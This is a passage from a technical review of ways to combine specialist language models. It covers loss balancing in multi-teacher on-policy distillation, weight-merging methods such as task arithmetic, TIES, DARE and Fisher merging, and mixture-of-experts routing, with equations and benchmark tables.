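The researchers found a better explanation in how the loss combined the domains. Their version averaged over all the tokens in a batch, so a long answer counted for more than a short one. If domain $d$ has $n_d$ prompts and an average answer length of $L_d$, its share of the tokens is

$$s_d = \frac{n_d L_d}{\sum_j n_j L_j}.$$

Mathematics and coding answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, but instruction-following answers averaged only 409. Instruction following therefore had only 0.99% of the tokens, despite having 20.3% of the prompts. To raise its share of the tokens to a third by adding prompts, the team would have needed about 34 times as many, which would have left little room in each batch for the other two domains.

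This imbalance depends on how the loss is averaged. Ma and colleagues' loss includes the factor $1/|y|$, which averages within each answer first, so every answer counts equally regardless of length.

### Three fixes

The first fix, token-share balancing, multiplies each domain's loss by its target share of tokens divided by its actual share. With a target of one third per domain, the weights were about 0.7 each for mathematics and coding and 33 for instruction following. The number of prompts stayed the same.

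Equal token shares did not keep the domains balanced for long, because each domain's share of the training signal also depends on the size of its advantages. As the student came closer to a teacher, the signal from that teacher shrank. Within 25 steps, the estimated share of the training signal from instruction following fell from 48.7% to about 9%, while the share from coding rose from 39.6% to 63.8%.

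The team considered whether to counteract this drift or go along with it. Counteracting it means giving more weight to domains with a small signal. In a test of that rule, instruction following kept improving, its signal kept shrinking and its weight more than tripled. Training collapsed at step 74. The second fix, *gap-following allocation*, does the opposite. With $m_d$ for the average size of the signal in domain $d$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the mean over domains, it multiplies the domain's weight by

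$$\frac{m_d}{m_{\text{ref}}},$$

limited to between 0.05 and 20, and then rescales all the weights to keep the size of the total loss constant. In the middle of the plain run, the signals were 0.028 for coding, 0.008 for mathematics and 0.003 for instruction following. At those values, coding would get about 72% of the token weight, mathematics 20% and instruction following 8%. Since each token's signal is already larger where the gap is larger, this rule counts the gap twice.

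The third fix addresses outdated advantages. Writing answers is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3 when it wrote the answer. The advantage is +0.69. If the first update raises the student's probability to 0.7, the correct advantage is now −0.15, but the stored advantage still pushes the probability up. *Reward refresh* recomputes the student's probability before every update and reuses the teacher's, which hasn't changed. RL software calculates the student's current probabilities anyway, so the refresh added no measurable time.

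The researchers added the fixes step by step:

| Training | Updates per batch | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Average | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MOPD | 1 | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| With token-share balancing | 1 | 20.55 | 19.57 | 47.53 | 29.22 | 53.1% |
| With gap-following as well | 1 | 21.00 | 19.31 | 49.50 | 29.94 | 63.9% |
| Plain MOPD | 4 | 21.62 | 19.72 | 46.49 | 29.28 | 54.0% |
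| With balancing and gap-following | 4 | 23.05 | 21.07 | 47.16 | 30.43 | 71.3% |
| With all three fixes | 4 | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |

Only part of the rise from 35.6% to 83.4% came from the fixes. Plain MOPD already reached 54.0% when the team collected four times as many answers per batch and made four updates from them. The single-teacher students also trained with four updates per batch, so the fairer estimate of the recovery lost by combining the teachers is 34 percentage points (88.0 − 54.0) rather than 52. The fixes restored 29 of those 34 points.

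Token-share balancing alone raised instruction following by almost 4 points and hardly changed the other domains, as expected from the diagnosis. The benefit of the second fix, gap-following, is less certain. With one update per batch, it raised instruction following by another 2 points, even though it was meant to favour domains with larger gaps. The team scored only one answer per question for instruction following, so chance may account for part of that gain.

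### The opposite imbalance

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* reports the opposite problem in Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Instruction following again supplied only about 1% of the tokens, but 94% of the 4-billion-parameter student's combined gradient at the start of training.

One reason is that this loss averages within each answer first, so short answers count as much as long ones. But this explains little of the imbalance, because averaging over all tokens would have lowered the share only to 88%. The advantages were also 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out in instruction following as in the whole batch, and about half as spread out in mathematics. A domain's share of the tokens is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the weights.

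Mathematics suffered as a result. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 52.2 before training and 50.2 after plain MOPD, although a student that learned only from the mathematics teacher reached 53.9. The proposed method, DN-MOPD, measures the standard deviation of the advantages in each domain, $\sigma_d$, and in the whole batch, $\sigma_{\text{all}}$. It multiplies the domain's advantages by

$$w_d = \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_d},$$

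limited to between 0.25 and 4. Instruction following usually ended up at the lower limit. Open-MOPD's first fix multiplies the same domain's weight by 33, while DN-MOPD divides it by 4, and each helped in its own setting.

DN-MOPD raised the 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics score to 54.0 and its overall average from 50.3 to 52.5. Simpler changes produced part of the gain in the average. Cutting instruction following to a quarter, with no other adjustment, added 1.8 points, and doubling mathematics added 1.2.

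The three 9-billion-parameter students described earlier, which each learned from one of these teachers, averaged 60.3 on their own skills. The student that learned from all three teachers averaged 58.4 with plain MOPD and 59.6 with DN-MOPD, which rescales the signals. Combining the teachers therefore lowered the average by 1.9 points with plain MOPD and 0.7 with DN-MOPD.

### A small loss is not the same as a skill

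Gap-following allocation assumes that a student that differs greatly from its teacher still has a lot to learn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, object that a student may phrase things differently from its teacher and still solve the tasks just as well. Their method checks both models' answers and gives a domain more weight when the student scores lower. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter teacher is an extreme case of the same problem, because closing the gap to it made the student worse.

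Liang and colleagues found similar evidence with six specialists. They trained the student mainly on questions that a specialist had answered correctly and the student initially had not. When they used random questions instead, the student matched its teachers' probabilities more closely but recovered less skill (77.4% compared with 91.3%). The student and its teachers probably already agreed on most of the random questions.

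They also retested the token problem. Plain MOPD, which averages the loss over all tokens, recovered 30.0%. Choosing prompts so that every specialist supplied the same number of tokens, which is another form of Open-MOPD's first idea, raised this to 69.2%. Plain MOPD gave the most weight to business tasks that required tools, yet the student scored lower on them after training (69.3) than before (72.9). Tasks with long answers can therefore take up much of the training signal without benefiting from it.

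NVIDIA's accounts don't report what happens without the self-teacher, the frozen copy that keeps the student near its starting point, but Liang and colleagues tested this. Their recovery rate fell from 91.3% to 60.8% without one, about as much as when they averaged the loss over all tokens. Forgetting and an unbalanced loss can thus each deprive a student of about a third of its possible gain.

### A medical teacher that did cause conflict

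Conflict between teachers is easier to see when the teachers are less alike. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematics, coding and medical teachers into a student with 4 billion parameters. The mathematics and coding teachers were specialised versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model, while the medical teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer.

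| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 15.4 | 53.0 | 41.0 |
| Three single-teacher students | 44.3 | 60.9 | 47.9 |
| Plain MOPD | 47.0 | 61.3 | 41.0 |
| Open-MOPD | 44.1 | 60.6 | 38.8 |
| ROAD MOPD | 47.3 | 62.9 | 48.5 |

Plain MOPD slightly beat the single-teacher students in mathematics and coding but lost the entire gain in medicine. When the student had only the medical teacher and one other, its medical score fell below where it had started. The medical teacher's different origin can't fully explain this, because the student learned well from that teacher alone. Open-MOPD's fixes left the student worse here than plain MOPD in all three domains. Tian and colleagues' loss function averages within each answer, which already removes the imbalance that the first fix corrects.

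The mathematics and coding gradients rarely conflicted with each other, but the medicine gradients conflicted with both in many layers. Gradients also conflicted more often when teachers disagreed more. Tian and colleagues sorted batches of answers by how strongly two teachers pulled in opposite directions from the starting model. In mathematics, gradients conflicted in 24% of batches in the fifth with the least disagreement and 40% in the fifth with the most. In medicine, the shares were 46% and 76%.

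ROAD MOPD has a second teacher score the same answer. It strengthens the training signal on tokens where both teachers would move the student in the same direction and weakens it where they would move the student in opposite directions. It then removes part of the gradient that would move the student away from the second teacher, but never shortens the gradient below a set fraction of its original length. With mathematics and medicine, the average score was 42.7 for plain MOPD and 47.9 for the full method. The token weights alone reached 47.7, and the gradient correction alone reached 46.8. Each part alone produced most of the gain, and each also changes how much each domain counts in training, so the results don't prove that gradient conflict caused the performance loss.

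Editing gradients can also fail because common optimisers such as AdamW combine each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones and rescale the result for each weight. This can turn a gradient that was safe for both domains into a step that harms one. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *UP-MOPD*, correct the final step instead. With medical and general teachers, their student averaged 60.0 over eight measures, compared with 59.0 when they corrected the gradient.

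In *Open-MOPD*, the balance of training mattered more than disagreement between teachers because the three teachers came from one checkpoint and rarely contradicted each other. But the medical results show that with a less closely related teacher, a student can lose a whole domain even when every prompt goes to the right teacher and that teacher works well alone.

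## Can the specialists' weights simply be combined?

Weight merging skips the long training that distillation needs. Its simplest version takes the average of the specialists' weights.

### Why an average can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks does not always produce a good network. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and its task is to return the input unchanged. It does this with $a = b = 1$ and also with $a = b = -1$. Averaging these solutions gives $a = b = 0$, which returns zero for every input. Large networks trained from different starting points can also perform the same computation with differently arranged weights. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that such networks need an extra step to match up their neurons before merging. Most merging methods avoid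 the problem by using specialists that all started from one checkpoint.

To test whether two models can be averaged, researchers measure the loss along a straight line between their weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The *loss barrier* between two models is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights minus the average of the losses at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the models lie in the same *basin*, a connected region of low loss. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model twice from the same weights and plotted the loss on the plane through the original and the two fine-tuned models. The low-loss region was bowl-shaped, and the best point lay between the models.

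Inside a basin, averaging can cancel out chance differences between training runs. If the best value of a weight is 5 and two runs stop at 4 and 6, their average is right. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 versions of the image model CLIP to recognise objects in photographs, using different training settings. The best version reached 80.38% accuracy, and a model made by averaging the weights of all 72 reached 79.97%. On five test sets with less typical images, however, the averaged model scored 51.45% and the best version 47.83%.

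A *greedy soup* did better on the standard test, at 81.03%. It adds models to the average one at a time, starting with the most accurate, and keeps each one only if accuracy on separate validation images doesn't fall.

Those 72 models all learned the same task, whereas specialists learn different ones. If the mathematics specialist needs a weight to be 4 and the coding specialist needs it to be 6, the average of 5 may suit neither.

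### Adding up the changes

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared checkpoint and $\theta_i$ the weights of specialist $i$. Its *task vector* is $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, the change that its training made. The uniform average of $K$ specialists is then

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau_i.$$

The average therefore contains only a fraction $1/K$ of each specialist's change. *Task arithmetic*, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, lets the developer choose that fraction:

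$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau_i.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/K$ gives the uniform average, and setting $\lambda = 1$ adds every change at full strength. Developers can also subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour.

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how much the changes overlap. If two specialists have the task vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the average keeps half of each change and the full sum keeps all of both. If both have the task vector $(1, 0)$, the average gives exactly the right change and the full sum doubles it.

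### Settling disagreements weight by weight

TIES, a method by Yadav and colleagues, is designed to keep opposing changes from cancelling out. It first sets the smallest entries in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

Suppose three specialists change one weight by +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1, and all three changes survive trimming. Their plain average is 0.17. Their total is +0.5, so TIES elects the positive sign, discards −0.2 and averages +0.6 and +0.1 to get 0.35. If trimming had removed the +0.1, the result would have been 0.6.

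DARE, by Le Yu and colleagues, makes task vectors sparse. It sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving entries by $1 - p$, so the expected change stays the same. With $p = 0.9$, an entry of 0.6 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 6.0 otherwise. If two specialists changed the same weight, both changes would survive only 1% of the time. Developers can add up the sparse task vectors or pass them to TIES.

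Both methods select which changes to keep only by their sizes and signs, or at random. In the TIES example, the specialist that lowered the weight by 0.2 may depend on that weight far more than the other two do.

### Fisher information as sensitivity

*Fisher information* measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in a weight. For a single weight $\theta$, it is

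$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)^2\right],$$

averaged over prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. For example, if a model answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then $F = p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. A small change in $\theta$ has much less effect on an answer that is almost certain.

*Fisher merging*, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2022, is an average weighted by sensitivity. Suppose one specialist has a weight at 0 with sensitivity 1, and another has it at 1 with sensitivity 9. The merged weight is

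$$\frac{1 \times 0 + 9 \times 1}{1 + 9} = 0.9.$$

The merged weight stays close to the more sensitive specialist's value. In the TIES example, if the specialist with the −0.2 change had sensitivity 10 and the others had sensitivity 1, Fisher merging would change the weight by −0.11. TIES would still change it by +0.35.

### Merging as an approximation to distillation

*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Zhuang et al., 2026) proves that Fisher merging and MOPD have the same objective when the specialists are close enough together. Let $f_d(\theta)$ be the reverse KL divergence between a student with weights $\theta$ and specialist $d$, averaged over that specialist's prompts. The proof approximates $f_d$ near the specialist's own weights, $\theta_d$.

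At $\theta = \theta_d$ the two models are identical, so $f_d = 0$. KL divergence is never negative, so this is a minimum and the slope is also zero. That leaves the curvature. For one weight and one prompt, write $\pi'$ and $\pi''$ for the first and second derivatives of an answer's probability. The second derivative of the divergence is

$$\sum_y \pi''\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_d} + 1\right) + \sum_y \frac{(\pi')^2}{\pi}.$$

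The logarithm is zero at $\theta_d$. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their second derivatives add up to 0 and the first sum disappears. The second sum is the Fisher information. For many weights, it becomes a matrix, $F_d$, that also records how weights act in combination. If domain $d$ has weight $p_d$ in training, the MOPD objective is therefore approximately

$$J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_d p_d\,(\theta - \theta_d)^\top F_d\,(\theta - \theta_d).$$

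At the minimum, the gradient $\sum_d p_d F_d(\theta - \theta_d)$ is zero, which gives

$$\theta^* = \left(\sum_d p_d F_d\right)^{-1}\sum_d p_d F_d\,\theta_d.$$

This is the formula for Fisher merging. In the example with specialists at 0 and 1, and with equal domain weights, Fisher merging gives 0.9, where the approximate MOPD loss is 0.225. At the plain average of 0.5, the approximate loss is 0.625.

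The formula also shows when the simpler methods are right. Suppose two specialists that started from $(0, 0)$ end at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If both domains are equally sensitive to both weights, the Fisher merge is the plain average, $(0.5, 0.5)$. If mathematics prompts are sensitive only to the first weight and coding prompts only to the second, the merge is the full sum, $(1, 1)$. How strongly a specialist's change should be applied therefore depends on how much it affects the other specialists' prompts.

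Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, found that separately fine-tuned Llama specialists had very similar sensitivities to changes in individual weights. They suggest this is why plain averaging often does about as well as more complicated methods. They estimated sensitivity from the squared gradients that the optimiser already stores for each weight. These estimates ignore how weights interact, so domains could still respond differently to a whole task vector.

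### What the proof assumes

The proof requires all the specialists to lie in one basin where the divergences are smooth. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance to the specialists, so it becomes less accurate as they move apart. The proof doesn't cover a teacher from another model family, such as the medical teacher in the previous section.

The proof also concerns the minimum of the loss, which a real distillation run may not reach, and the lowest loss doesn't guarantee the highest benchmark score. Liu and colleagues' objective measures divergence over whole answers, so long answers count for more than in Ma and colleagues' version.

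The exact formula is also impractical for large models, because $F_d$ would have about $10^{19}$ entries for a model with 3 billion weights. Liu and colleagues therefore consider only merges of the form $\theta_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j \tau_j$, so they only have to choose one coefficient $\alpha_j$ per specialist.

To choose the coefficients, they measure how each specialist's training changed the log-probability of a piece of text, $r_j = \log \pi_j - \log \pi_0$. For small changes, the merged model's log-probability should change by about $\sum_j \alpha_j r_j$. On text from specialist $d$, the change should ideally be $r_d$, so the error is

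$$\mathcal{L}_d(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_d\left[\left(\sum_j \alpha_j r_j - r_d\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose mathematics training raised a token's log-probability by 0.5, coding training raised it by 0.2 and instruction-following training left it unchanged. With coefficients of 0.6 for mathematics and coding, the merged model raises it by 0.42, a squared error of 0.0064 relative to the mathematics specialist's 0.5. The method picks the coefficients that minimize the largest of the three domain errors. It needs prompts from each domain but no correct answers.

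### Testing the merge against a distilled student

Liu and colleagues tested this on the three specialists from *Open-MOPD* and a distilled student that the same project had released. They ran all the benchmarks themselves, and the specialists scored higher than in the original paper, so these figures are not comparable with those in the previous section:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Average | Recovery rate |
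|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 16.49 | 17.05 | 42.52 | 25.35 | 0% |
| Uniform average | 20.81 | 19.15 | 44.77 | 28.24 | 28% |
| Distilled student | 24.53 | 21.18 | 47.12 | 30.93 | 54% |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | 24.35 | 22.81 | 46.77 | 31.31 | 58% |
| Fisher merge, equal domain weights | 24.11 | 23.59 | 47.99 | 31.90 | 63% |
| Merge with smallest worst error | 23.86 | 24.09 | 49.60 | 32.52 | 69% |
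| After the second phase | 23.93 | 24.63 | 50.52 | 33.03 | 74% |
| Three specialists | 27.24 | 26.27 | 53.52 | 35.68 | 100% |

The best merge without further training scored 32.52, compared with 30.93 for the distilled student. Choosing its coefficients took less than 2 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), while distillation had taken 144. The coefficients were 0.60 for mathematics, 0.62 for coding and 0.80 for instruction following, all well above the 0.33 used in a uniform average. When the team set every task vector's coefficient to 1.5, the average score fell to 22.48, below the shared checkpoint's score.

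Choosing a good overall merging strength seems to matter more than the details of the theory. With a single coefficient of 0.63 for all three specialists, the Fisher merge scored 31.96, no worse than with separate coefficients. The lead over distillation also depends on how the method weights the domains. Dividing each domain's error by the typical size of that specialist's changes produced four merges that scored between 28.99 and 30.86, all below the distilled student. The proof holds for any domain weights, so it doesn't show which ones to use.

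In the second phase, Liu and colleagues trained a copy of the merged model on mathematics alone, the domain with the largest relative error, and added one eighth of the resulting change back to the merge. This raised the average to 33.03, but mathematics gained only 0.07 points, while instruction following gained 0.92. When they added a quarter of the change instead, instruction following fell 1.78 points below the merge. These swings suggest that much of the half-point gain may be chance.

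A repeat of the test used a mathematics and a coding specialist based on Qwen3-4B. The merge averaged 53.34, compared with 52.46 for ordinary distillation and 53.79 for a variant that pushes the student beyond its teachers. A uniform average of their weights scored only 36.75. So far, the evidence that a well-scaled merge can match distillation covers only two or three specialists from the same checkpoint.

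### Do the task vectors overlap?

If specialists change the weights in unrelated directions, adding their task vectors should do less damage. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared the task vectors of two RL specialists based on Qwen3-8B. One learned the easiest tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, and the other learned the medium ones. Their task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10.

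McClendon checked that this wasn't caused by training with *LoRA*, which restricts each change to a small number of directions. Random changes of the same form had a cosine below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from one specialist's training run had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine between the two specialists rose from 0.002 to 0.10 during training, so they had learned something in common.

Where both specialists had changed a weight, the changes went in the same direction 51.9% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. With so little agreement, TIES has little basis for choosing a direction, because it keeps the larger of two opposing changes whether or not that change matters more. The TIES merge solved 24 of 168 test tasks. A merge that averaged shared changes and strengthened those only one specialist had made solved 26. A model trained on both sets of tasks through joint RL solved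 27.

A tie on 168 tasks is weak evidence that merging is as good as joint RL. Joint RL had a higher average share of checks passed per task, at 0.54 compared with 0.45 and 0.46 for the merges, and the difference was statistically significant. The medium-task specialist alone also outscored the merges, at 0.52. McClendon warns against treating the merges' lower scores as a loss of ability, because each model was trained only once and the specialist solved fewer whole tasks than the merges. But a few lucky successes affect partial credit less than they affect the number of whole tasks solved, so partial credit deserves at least as much attention as the tie.

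A low cosine is also an incomplete guide to interference, because the cosine counts every weight equally, while a model may be far more sensitive to some weights than to others. According to McClendon, one earlier study made merges collapse by raising the cosine while keeping each specialist equally good, but another found only a weak link between the cosine and merging success.

Liu and colleagues measure overlap by comparing how specialists change the probabilities of the same text, which is closer to behaviour. The correlation was 0.31 between the mathematics and coding specialists, but only about 0.04 between the instruction-following specialist and either of them. This is consistent with the instruction-following specialist having the largest coefficient in the best merge.

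### How long should the specialists train?

Developers usually merge each specialist at the point in training where it does best on its own validation data. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested this practice with LoRA specialists in five domains, based on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They saved each specialist at eight points, from a quarter of its best training time to five times as long, and merged specialists from matching points.

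Plain averaging worked best with specialists trained for 25% to 75% of their best training time. When they were trained for five times their best time, its average accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points. TIES worked best with overtrained specialists, at 1.5 to 3 times the usual length for the two smaller models and 3 to 5 times for the largest. With the extra training, it gained 2.5 to 8.7 points over stopping at the usual point. Training time had less effect on DARE followed by TIES. The rate at which merged models refused harmful requests also depended on the method and the training time.

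Kozodoi and colleagues explain this with a comparison to random forests, which average many decision trees that each fit their training data too closely. Longer training teaches a specialist more about its domain but also adds accidental changes to its weights. Plain averaging passes these changes on to the merged model, while TIES filters out many of them by trimming and discarding opposing signs. The specialists also stayed close enough to merge. The loss barrier between them grew with training but remained below 0.35 even at five times the usual training length.

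The advice to overtrain may not apply widely. Horoi and colleagues found in 2025 that overtraining also harmed TIES and DARE merges of smaller image and text models. Kozodoi and colleagues think their larger models and less restrictive form of LoRA may explain the difference. In both studies, though, plain averaging worked worse when specialists trained too long, so the specialist that performs best on its own is not necessarily the best one to merge.

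### Repairing the largest gaps

In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied seven merging methods to three sets of five specialists, based on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the merged models scored 12.13 points below the best specialist in each domain. The gap was 22.97 points in instruction following and 16.77 in safety, but only 2.27 in multilingual tasks.

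Their method, SigMerge, starts from an ordinary merge and strengthens selected changes. It works in three steps:

1. It decides what share of each layer's weights to adjust, from 10% where the specialists conflict most to 45% where they conflict least.
2. It divides that share among the domains in proportion to their gaps. If three domains have gaps of 20, 10 and 10 points and a layer has a share of 40%, they get 20%, 10% and 10% of its weights.
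3. Starting with the domain furthest behind, it picks the weights that the specialist changed most, skips any that another domain has already claimed, and adds 60% of the specialist's change.

SigMerge reduced the average gap to 5.77 points and improved all 21 combinations of merging method and specialist set. Domains with larger gaps generally gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Part of this correlation is expected, because those domains receive more weights and have more room to improve. Tung and colleagues ran a better test by giving every domain an equal share in one merge from each set of specialists. The average score fell by 5 to 11 points, which was about as much as SigMerge had gained, or more.

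After the repair, instruction following and safety recovered only about half of what they had lost. SigMerge also needs scored test questions from every domain to measure the gaps, so it can't repair untested skills.

### Training specialists not to interfere

Developers can also prepare specialists for merging. Ramesh and colleagues first measured the damage from merging unprepared ones. When they added the full task vectors of seven other image specialists to a model that read house numbers with 97.6% accuracy, its accuracy fell to 41.0%.

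Their method, Resolving Interference, trains each specialist a little further with two goals. On prompts from its own domain, it should keep the probabilities it had before. On prompts from the other domains, it should return to those of the shared checkpoint. With $D$ for the KL divergence between output probabilities, the loss for specialist $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim i}\big[D(\theta_i, \theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{others}}\big[D(\theta_0, \theta)\big].$$

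The second part makes the other domains less sensitive to the specialist's change. Under the Fisher formula, this is what lets developers add task vectors at full strength. When Ramesh and colleagues repeated the house-number experiment with task vectors from specialists prepared this way, the model kept 94.9% accuracy.

They also merged five language specialists, one each for instruction following, coding, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning. AdaMerging, one of the methods in the table, adjusts the merging coefficients to make the merged model's answers more confident.

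| Merging method | Llama 8B, original specialists | Llama 8B, prepared specialists | Gemma 9B, original specialists | Gemma 9B, prepared specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 65.1 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| TIES | 64.7 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| AdaMerging | 58.4 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| No merging, each specialist in its own domain | 66.5 | – | 68.6 | – |

Some merged models have a higher average score than the specialists, even though they are worse at one skill. Merging the prepared Llama specialists with TIES gave a score of 54.6 in instruction following, up from 44.4 without preparation but still below the specialist's 60.8. Higher scores on the safety and mathematics tests made up for this in the average.

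Preparation took 500 training steps per language specialist, so this merging method requires training. It also used the test questions, though not their answers. In an image experiment, using separate validation images instead gave most of the benefit, raising accuracy from 85.4% to 88.0%, compared with 88.7% with test images.

The loss from merging also varies a lot between studies. Tung and colleagues merged the same five Llama specialists with task arithmetic and got an average score of 48.4, while Ramesh and colleagues got 65.1 even without preparation. The teams used different sets of benchmarks, and Ramesh and colleagues searched for good merging settings. A badly tuned merge can therefore make interference look much worse than it has to be.

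### Merging publicly released models

Developers who train their own specialists can control the starting checkpoint, the training time and the division of skills. Hitit and colleagues tested merging without that control. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, they collected twelve fine-tuned versions that other people had published for overlapping or even conflicting purposes. They merged random groups of 2 to 12 versions and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning.

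Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably beat both the original model and every version in the merge, and its average gain was usually less than 1%. Its scores rose as more versions were merged. TIES stayed close to the original model's score, partly because its settings kept only the largest 10% of each model's changes and then multiplied the merged change by 0.1, which left little room for improvement or damage.

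This experiment tests whether merging can produce a better general model, not how much of each specialist's skill it preserves. A merged model could keep most of a specialist's skill and still show no gain if these benchmarks don't test that skill. Still, the small gains suggest that good results with carefully matched specialists may not carry over to models that happen to share a starting checkpoint.

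## Does routing between separate specialists avoid interference?

Routing keeps several sets of weights instead of merging them, and chooses which to use for each input. A service can send a whole prompt to one of several complete specialists, such as a coding model. In a *mixture of experts* (MoE), a router inside one network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called MoE experts, and chooses again at every MoE layer. Beam has 256 MoE experts in each of 49 layers and uses 8 of them per token, so each token uses only 23.4 billion of the model's 501.3 billion parameters. An MoE expert can't answer a question by itself, and its role doesn't have to match a subject that people would recognize.

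### How a router chooses

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $n$ parallel ones, $E_1$ to $E_n$, while all tokens still share the attention part. For a token with internal representation $x$, the router computes a score $r_i$ for each MoE expert and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

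$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

It then selects the $k$ highest, a set $T$, and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x).$$

Suppose four MoE experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, only the first two run. If they return 10 and 4, the layer's output is 0.64 × 10 + 0.24 × 4 = 7.4. Many models first rescale the selected probabilities to add up to 1. Here they become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 8.4.

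A token sends no gradient to the feed-forward networks it skips, so two tasks can conflict in one of these networks only if both use it. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) derives an upper limit on this conflict, and shared MoE experts contribute most to that limit. If two tokens each picked 2 of 8 MoE experts at random, they would share at least one 46% of the time. With 8 of 256, as in Beam, the figure would be 23%. Real routers don't choose at random, so interference depends on whether they send different skills to different experts.

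### Do MoE experts match human subjects?

In standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the experts mostly don't specialise by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found that they tend to specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of a standard model's experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or history, the model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain.

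Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, studied ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and reached the opposite conclusion. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views by looking at individual neurons. The neurons that matter for a domain are concentrated in a few MoE experts, which the router favours, but the same neurons often serve several domains. The router can therefore favour certain MoE experts for mathematics without keeping mathematics separate from coding.

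Developers can train a model to divide work more clearly among its experts. EMO restricts each document to a limited pool of MoE experts, on the assumption that a document usually stays on one subject. When run with a quarter of its experts, the model lost only about 1 point. The restriction made the full model slightly worse. It scored below a standard MoE on four of five groups of tests and averaged about 1 point less.

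### From separate models to one MoE

Another approach is to train the specialists first and then build a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model from them. The predecessor of this approach, Branch-Train-Merge (2022), kept each specialist as a complete model. It compared each input with the specialists' training data, picked the specialists whose data was most similar, and averaged their next-token probabilities. The specialists shared no weights, and the router needed no training.

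In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) turned such specialists into a single network. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and kept the original as a fourth model. In each layer, they used the four models' feed-forward networks as MoE experts, with two active per token. They averaged all other weights, including attention and the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers. They then trained the whole network, including a new router, on 80 billion tokens from all the domains.

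| Model | Mathematics | Coding | World knowledge | Average of twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Specialist in that domain | 29.2 | 36.0 | 39.5 | – |
| Branch-Train-Merge, two specialists | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 43.4 |
| Dense model, same data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained MoE, similar compute | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
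| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

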